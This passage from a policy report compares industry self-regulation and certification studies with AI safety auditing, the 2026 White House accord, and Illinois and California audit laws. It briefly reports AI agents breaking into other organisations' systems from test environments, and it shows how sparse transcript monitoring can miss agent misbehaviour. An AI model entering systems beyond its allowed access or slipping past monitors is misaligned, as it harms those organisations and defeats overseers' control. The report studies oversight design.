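The members then improved more slowly than the non-members. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the whole period, so Responsible Care could easily have looked like a success without a comparison to companies outside it.

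The evidence that membership made companies worse is weaker. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record at other times, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But few companies joined or left, so this test had little power to detect a difference. Members may also have reported their emissions more fully than non-members. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up improvement among its members, and may have slowed it by partly shielding poor performers from scrutiny.

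King and Lenox proposed that a programme like Responsible Care needs penalties and "informed outsiders" who can check on its members. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) quotes the programme's reply to the research that it had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report credited the research with a direct role in improving Responsible Care.

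### After certification became compulsory

The association launched certification in 2005 and required every member to complete its first outside audits by the end of 2007. According to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), accredited audit firms visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants, and the company must renew its certificate every three years. The auditors check that the company has a system for setting environmental goals and working towards them, but they do not hold it to any particular level of emissions.

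Vidovic and colleagues compared how toxic air emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. This early draft covers 935 plants, 409 of which belonged to members, from 1996 to 2010. They left out plants that moved between the two groups so that they would not mistake the effect of a sale for an effect of certification.

The draft's results depend on how reductions are measured. In a simple comparison, the gap between members' plants and the others narrowed by about 58,000 pounds of emissions per plant. But members' plants emitted much more to begin with, so the same percentage cut would remove more pounds. A 20 per cent cut removes 40,000 pounds at a plant emitting 200,000, but only 10,000 at a plant emitting 50,000. When the researchers compared percentage changes, they found no significant effect of certification on average, although there were signs of one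 in 2009 and 2010.

The final version of the study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), gives a clearer result. Across 821 plants, it found no statistically discernible average effect of certification on emissions under a variety of assumptions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic studied 1,136 facilities over the same period in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* and found no significant effect on the likelihood or severity of accidents.

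Certification may have had an effect that was too small to detect or took longer than five years to appear. The results are still disappointing, because many people expected certification to repair the programme. At least three explanations are plausible, though the studies don't test them against one another. The certificate covers management systems, and a company can have a well-run system with unambitious goals. Government rules covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities by 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988, which left less for certification to add. And certifiers who depend on their clients for work have little reason to be strict, as in the usual Gujarat system.

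According to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), nearly 1,200 member facilities undergo third-party audits. Since 2017, members' sulphur oxide emissions have fallen by 45 per cent, while their emissions of hazardous air pollutants have risen by 2 per cent, with 14 per cent more facilities reporting them. Without the same figures for non-members, we cannot tell whether the audits contributed to either change.

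### ISO 14001 and the companies that choose it

ISO 14001 is the environmental counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI. It too certifies a company's procedures rather than its results, and the evidence on it is more favourable than that on Responsible Care. According to Vidovic and colleagues, *Covenants with weak swords* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found that certified American facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a separate study by Potoski and Prakash of about 3,700 American facilities, found that certification also improved compliance with government rules. But Vidovic and colleagues also cite a 2005 study that found no correlation between certification and lower emissions. They distrust several early favourable studies that relied on questionnaires, because the people who answered had probably also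 decided to seek the certificate.

The main difficulty is that companies choose whether to get certified. Blackman points out in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?* that a scheme will have limited effects if it mostly attracts companies that already meet its standard.

Nemati, Zheng and Hu, in *ISO-14001 Standard and Firms’ Environmental Performance*, tried to correct for this in a study of American factories that make vehicles and other transport equipment. They used an instrumental variable, something that makes a factory more likely to get certified but does not otherwise affect its pollution. Suppose, for example, that a large carmaker suddenly demands certificates from all its suppliers. Both clean and dirty suppliers would then get certified, and a researcher could compare them with similar factories that sell to other carmakers. Any difference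 in pollution would be more likely to come from the certificate than from differences between factories that choose to get certified and those that don't.

Nemati and colleagues also estimated the effect of certification separately for cleaner and dirtier factories. Certification reduced on-site toxic releases at the 10 per cent of factories that released the most, but it did not reduce the waste that factories sent elsewhere. As in Gujarat, the gains were at the most polluting plants, so an average across all plants could easily hide them.

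This method works only if the instrument affects pollution solely through certification. If the carmaker in the example also gave its suppliers cleaner equipment, the estimate would wrongly attribute the equipment's effect to the certificate. Arimura, Darnall and colleagues (2016) warn in *The effect of ISO 14001 on environmental performance* that the usual corrections of this kind may not be sufficient. They also found that ISO 14001's effect on pollution varied between countries and types of environmental impact, which may explain some of the disagreement among earlier studies.

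### What carries over to AI

The Gujarat reforms would suit AI systems that can be checked with a simple, repeatable test. A health regulator could collect a fee from every company that sells software like Fernhill's, assign auditors by lottery, and have a second laboratory repeat a fifth of the tests on fresh messages. If an auditor reported that a program missed 6 of 300 urgent messages and the laboratory counted 18 of 300, chance would be unlikely to explain the difference. The same approach could work for the selection rates of hiring software or the delivery of housing ads.

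Repeat checks would work much less well for the risks that METR examined at Anthropic, because they expose a dishonest auditor only if two honest auditors would get roughly the same answer. Two honest experts can disagree about whether a model might sabotage safety research, so a bonus for agreeing with the second expert could reward guessing what that expert thinks. Brundage and colleagues add that AI companies' claims are often too vague to verify at all.

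Measuring pollution takes some judgment too. King and Lenox had to weight each chemical by how harmful it is, and their weights correlated at only 0.13 with those of a rival system from Purdue University. But emissions were measured in pounds, so King and Lenox could redo the analysis with the Purdue weights, and their findings did not change. Nobody can yet run a comparable check on an estimate of catastrophic risk from AI, because people disagree even about what to count.

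The supply of auditors also differs. Forty-two audit firms worked at the Gujarat plants in the first year, and they were interchangeable. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced AI. These evaluators also need time to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need this kind of start-up time.

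Even if someone else paid them, AI evaluators would still depend on the companies for access to future models, and Brundage and colleagues note that this may discourage them from publishing unwelcome findings. Gujarat's regulator could require a plant to use the auditor assigned to it by lottery. Brundage and colleagues consider funding from insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy, without yet recommending any of them, but none would give an AI evaluator the same right of entry.

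Honest audit reports also need consequences to change behavior. The worst polluters in Gujarat had reason to fear that the regulator would cut off their electricity, but an employer in New York whose hiring software gets a poor impact ratio can publish the number and keep using the software.

The chemical studies were possible only because federal law made companies inside and outside Responsible Care report the same emissions to the same register. King and Lenox thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI has no such register. If every seller of message-sorting software had to publish its miss rate on a common test each year, researchers could compare audited sellers with unaudited ones without anyone's permission.

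## The 2026 White House accord and the first state audit laws

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to have outsiders check their safety controls. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The six companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Microsoft and Amazon had signed the 2023 White House commitments but did not sign the accord.

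The accord is voluntary. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Trump called it "morally binding" and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord provides for outside checks, but each company finds its own auditor.

### Four commitments and their deadlines

The accord describes four "layers of controls and audits". Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force in December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

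| Layer | What each company should do | First deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and ensure they do not hack into other systems | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work as intended and that problems get fixed | Form the team by December 31 |
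| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work as intended | Hire one by December 31 |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that problems get fixed | Aim to meet by January 31 |

The White House published these dates on December 3, so it is too early to tell whether the companies will meet them. Its list names SpaceX in place of xAI, which signed in September.

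The promise about hacking is the easiest to check, because a single break-in would show that the controls had failed. It also responds to real events. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta has disclosed an incident of its own, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

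### Working as intended

Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a company's policy is to have staff read a random 1 per cent of its AI agents' transcripts, and one agent misbehaves in 20 of them. The chance that staff read at least one of the 20 is about 18 per cent. An auditor who confirmed that staff read the full 1 per cent every week could still truthfully report that the control was operating as intended.

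Accountants ask separately whether a control is well designed and whether people operate it consistently. The accord's wording clearly calls for an answer to the second question. A company would keep its promise by asking its auditor only that question, but it can ask both if it wants a meaningful audit.

Another difficulty is that the companies are due to hire auditors a month before they need minimum standards for their controls, so an auditor could start work with nothing to audit against. The auditor might then help write the standards, and would end up judging its own work. It would be better if the company finished its standards first and the auditor then said publicly whether they were strict enough.

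The board committee may also meet before it has any audit results. An audit at even the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels takes a few weeks to a few months, and the December agreement sets no deadline for finishing one. A January meeting could still be useful if the directors asked who had chosen the auditor, which systems the contract left out, and whether the auditor could come to them without going through management.

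### What the accord leaves open

The signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that they also did not define independence or set rules for conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is correct. To have an outside auditor by December 31, a company could pay a consultancy to read its policies for two weeks or give specialists six months with its logs, staff and unreleased models.

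Schellman's case shows how hard it would be to define independence. The firm certified Anthropic's AI management system before the accord. A strict rule might bar it from auditing Anthropic's safety controls because of that commercial relationship, while a looser one might bar only firms that helped design the controls. Desai recommends that auditors disclose such relationships before starting work, which would at least let readers judge an auditor's independence for themselves.

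The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also covers two kinds of work. Evaluators such as METR mostly test models and examine arguments about risk, while accounting and certification firms mostly check whether people follow procedures. Anthropic and OpenAI could plausibly name an evaluator they already work with. But METR's earlier reviews largely addressed different questions from the one in the accord, so a company that relabelled such a review would learn little about whether its controls work.

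The signatories wrote that the four layers would give the public confidence in the technology, but they did not promise to publish any audit reports. Under the accord, the auditor's findings go to the board committee. Customers might therefore learn only that an audit took place, as they would under the weakest of Homewood and colleagues' three designs for compliance reviews. The accord also sets no minimum for the auditor's access.

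The accord is similarly vague about bad results. It says the internal team and the board committee should ensure that someone fixes the problems, but it sets no deadline and does not require a company to delay a release in the meantime. Suppose an auditor finds in March that a company's monitoring fails whenever agents work overnight. The directors could halt overnight work until engineers repair the monitoring, or accept the risk until the next model arrives in June. The accord does not rule out the second choice, and outsiders might never hear about it.

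Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the accord as a start, and according to its text, the steps may eventually become law. That is a fair defence of a first agreement, but it would be stronger if the companies supplied the missing terms themselves.

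They may get some of those terms from an industry body. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed the idea in a July essay. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. Common tests would make audits of different companies comparable. But without powers like the Authority's to punish members, the body might come to resemble the chemical industry's early Responsible Care programme.

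### Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators

Also in September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, offered to embed outside evaluators in the company. Unlike a visitor who reads a finished report, embedded evaluators could watch staff make decisions and follow up an odd remark the same day.

Events at OpenAI suggest why this might matter. According to Duball, The New York Times used company emails to report that OpenAI executives had ignored staff concerns about the security of the company's models months before the Hugging Face break-in. An auditor who visited for a week and asked for the security policy would probably not have seen those emails, and might not have known to ask for them. An evaluator who worked in the building could have heard about the concerns in time to act on them.

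One objection is that embedded evaluators may lose their independence. They would eat lunch with the people they assess and rely on them for daily help. They might hope for a job at the company, or come to share its view of which risks are normal. Even an honest evaluator who has watched a team work hard for six months may find it difficult to write that the team's safeguards are poor.

Several rules could reduce the problem. Someone other than the company could employ the evaluators and decide when their assignments end. The evaluators could serve fixed terms and agree not to join the company for a period afterwards. A second group with no friends at the company could check a sample of their conclusions, as the engineering colleges in Gujarat did when they repeated auditors' pollution readings. But very short terms would lose most of the benefit of embedding.

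Even a fully independent evaluator may be unable to show readers its evidence. In October, Anthropic gave METR unusually deep access but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Deeper access may well make redactions more common, because evaluators will see more commercial secrets. Evaluators therefore need a firm right to publish unfavourable conclusions even when the evidence must stay confidential.

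### Illinois makes audits a legal duty

A state law can require what is voluntary under the accord, but California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) does so only in part. It requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and allows fines if they don't, but it does not make them hire an outside auditor. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance elsewhere.

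Illinois added audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which provides for them from 2028. The auditor is to check whether a developer has complied with the Act and with its own safety framework.

| | White House accord | California SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | State law | State law |
| Outside audit | Promised | Not required | Required |
| What the auditor judges | Whether controls work as intended | – | Compliance with the Act and the developer's framework |
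| Timing of the audit | Hire an auditor by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing | – | From 2028 |

The Illinois criteria are firmer than the accord's because an auditor can compare a company's written framework with what the company did. If the framework calls for a test before every release, the auditor can list the releases and check whether each was tested, and a company that skipped a test would find it hard to argue that it had intended to run it.

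An audit of this kind can establish that a developer kept its promises, which is useful because so many of those promises have gone unchecked. It is much weaker evidence that the models are safe, because a company could fully comply with a weak framework, and the best one that Stelling and colleagues graded earned about a third of the possible score.

The law could even encourage weaker promises. Suppose Fernhill had to undergo a similar audit. Its policy forbids releasing any version that misses more than 2 per cent of urgent messages, and its newest version misses 3 per cent. The auditor will report a breach if Fernhill releases that version under the current policy, but not if Fernhill first raises the limit to 5 per cent, even though patients get the same program either way. A developer can loosen its framework only as far as whatever minimum the Act sets. It would also help if auditors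 listed every change a company made to its framework during the year and noted which ones loosened it.

The public benefit will depend on what auditors are allowed to see, how much of their reports is published and how the state responds to a breach. New York City's experience with hiring software shows how badly a mandatory audit can work when the authorities barely look for violations. Congress could also intervene before the first Illinois audits. It has considered overriding state AI laws, although Duball describes it as at an impasse.

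### Rules for the auditors themselves

Other state bills address who may audit and by what standard, a question the accord's signatories skipped. California's SB 813 concerns standards. As introduced in 2025, it would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in injury lawsuits. California's AB 1405 would have auditors register with the state, and Virginia's HB 797 concerns licensing. All three could change or fail in the legislature, so auditors and developers may want to check their current text and status before planning around them.

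Registration is the mildest of these approaches. It identifies auditors to the public and gives people somewhere to complain, but it need not involve checking whether auditors do good work. It would still have been useful in New York, where researchers had to search employers' websites to discover that one auditor had apparently never failed a tool. If the register also held the audit reports, anyone could find such a pattern quickly.

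A licence can do more than registration, because the state can refuse it to an incompetent auditor and revoke it from a dishonest one. But unlike registration, licensing risks excluding too many auditors. A test written for accountants could exclude many of the few specialists who evaluate the most advanced AI. A test that only those specialists could pass would leave developers with very few auditors to choose from.

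The legal protection in the original SB 813 would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification voluntarily, but an equally strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. The attorney general could have countered this by having someone else retest a sample of certified models and withdrawing approval from any certifier whose results the retests did not confirm.
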